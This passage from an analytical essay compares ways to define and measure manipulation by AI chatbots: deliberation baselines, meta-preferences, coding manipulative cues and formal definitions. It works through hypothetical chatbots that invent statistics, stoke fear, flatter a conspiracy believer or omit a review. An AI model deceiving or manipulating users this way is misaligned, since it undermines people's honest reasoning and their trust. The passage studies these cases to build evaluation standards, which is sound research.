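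Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar results don't imply similar causes. If deliberation would raise average support for cash grants by 15 points, a chatbot that produced the same rise with invented statistics would match it. A chatbot could also match deliberation less closely because it gave people better information than the poll's experts did. The comparison is most useful as a warning, since a large difference gives researchers a reason to read the conversations.

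There may not be a single considered view to compare people with, either. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people form preferences partly while answering questions about them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two figures contain the same information. Researchers could ask the question in several ways and treat the answers as a range. If the woman's considered rating would fall between 50 and 80 depending on the wording, they could object to a chatbot that moved her to 95 but not to one that moved her to 55.

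### Preferences about one's own preferences

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) think that people should decide for themselves which changes to their preferences are welcome. Someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so he would welcome a recommender that taught him to.

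People also have preferences about what causes them to change, and these preferences are how the standard separates the first three conversations. If the woman wants only honest evidence to change her mind, the lie and the fear are unwelcome even though they lead her to a true belief.

The main objection, which Ashton and Franklin raise themselves, is that a system could first change what people want to want, and then change everything else with their approval. Ashton and Franklin expect these second-order preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones but don't know how hard it would be to change them. Researchers could record the second-order preferences before a person uses the chatbot and judge the chatbot by that record. But this would also hold people to wishes they had sincerely outgrown, as using Bob's initial scores would.

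Some people do not want honest evidence. A man attached to a conspiracy theory may prefer that nobody challenge it, so accurate arguments would count against the chatbot but flattery would not. Asking a general question before any topic comes up might avoid some of this, since he probably would not say that he wants chatbots to invent statistics.

Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people about changes before and after they happen. They note that companies have an incentive to ignore some answers, such as a wish to spend less time on Facebook, and that respecting other answers might be unethical. In the conspiracy experiments, people who heard the case for a false theory came away trusting AI more, which is another reason not to rely on approval given afterwards.

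### The methods used

Counting manipulative cues doesn't require knowing what the woman should have believed. Developers can do it before they release a model, and the count includes attempts that fail. Its failure to predict belief change is not a decisive objection, because a con artist whose victim sees through him has still tried to cheat her.

The harder problem is that the same words can be manipulative in one situation and appropriate in another. A chatbot that warns someone about an approaching flood should sound urgent, and the person should be afraid. Coders can allow for this by counting only false urgency or excessive fear, and some of the cues on Google DeepMind's list already include the word "false". But coders then have to know how dangerous the flood is, so this standard, like accuracy, depends partly on the facts.

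A list of cues can also be incomplete. The eight cues come from the work of El-Sayed and colleagues, who hold that deception always bypasses a person's reasoning, yet they don't include invented statistics. Omissions are even harder to detect. If the chatbot had changed the subject when the woman mentioned the review, the transcript might have contained nothing to count.

### Whether beliefs have to change

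Under some of these standards, a conversation can be manipulative without shifting a belief. Method coding doesn't use belief shifts, and Tarsney's definition covers choices as well as beliefs. For beliefs, his definition depends on how far the user's belief is from the one she would endorse, which researchers can't calculate from the shift alone.

The definition reconstructed from the formal literature doesn't strictly require a shift either. It compares the woman's final state with that of an ideal reasoner who had the same information. But that reasoner would not have read the review, and might well believe in a convincing but invented trial, unless the reasoner knew how the chatbot chose what to say. The definition could therefore miss both the lie and the omission of the review.

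Giving the ideal reasoner all the public evidence fixes only one of these. If the ideal reasoner would end up at 80, the chatbot that opposes a basic income gains by keeping the woman at 40, so it counts as manipulating her even though her rating didn't change. The chatbot that invented a statistic still doesn't count, because the definition requires the system to gain from her departure from the ideal. That chatbot supports a basic income, so it would have gained more from her at 80 than at 55.

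A definition of manipulation needs a rule about methods, or about how she wants to be influenced, to cover that lie. Belief ratings would then show whether and how well the lie worked. Regulators could prohibit invented statistics without measuring anyone's beliefs, but a law that required proof of a harmful effect on belief would need a comparison with people who heard the real statistic. Those people also reach 55 in this example, so the comparison would show no effect.
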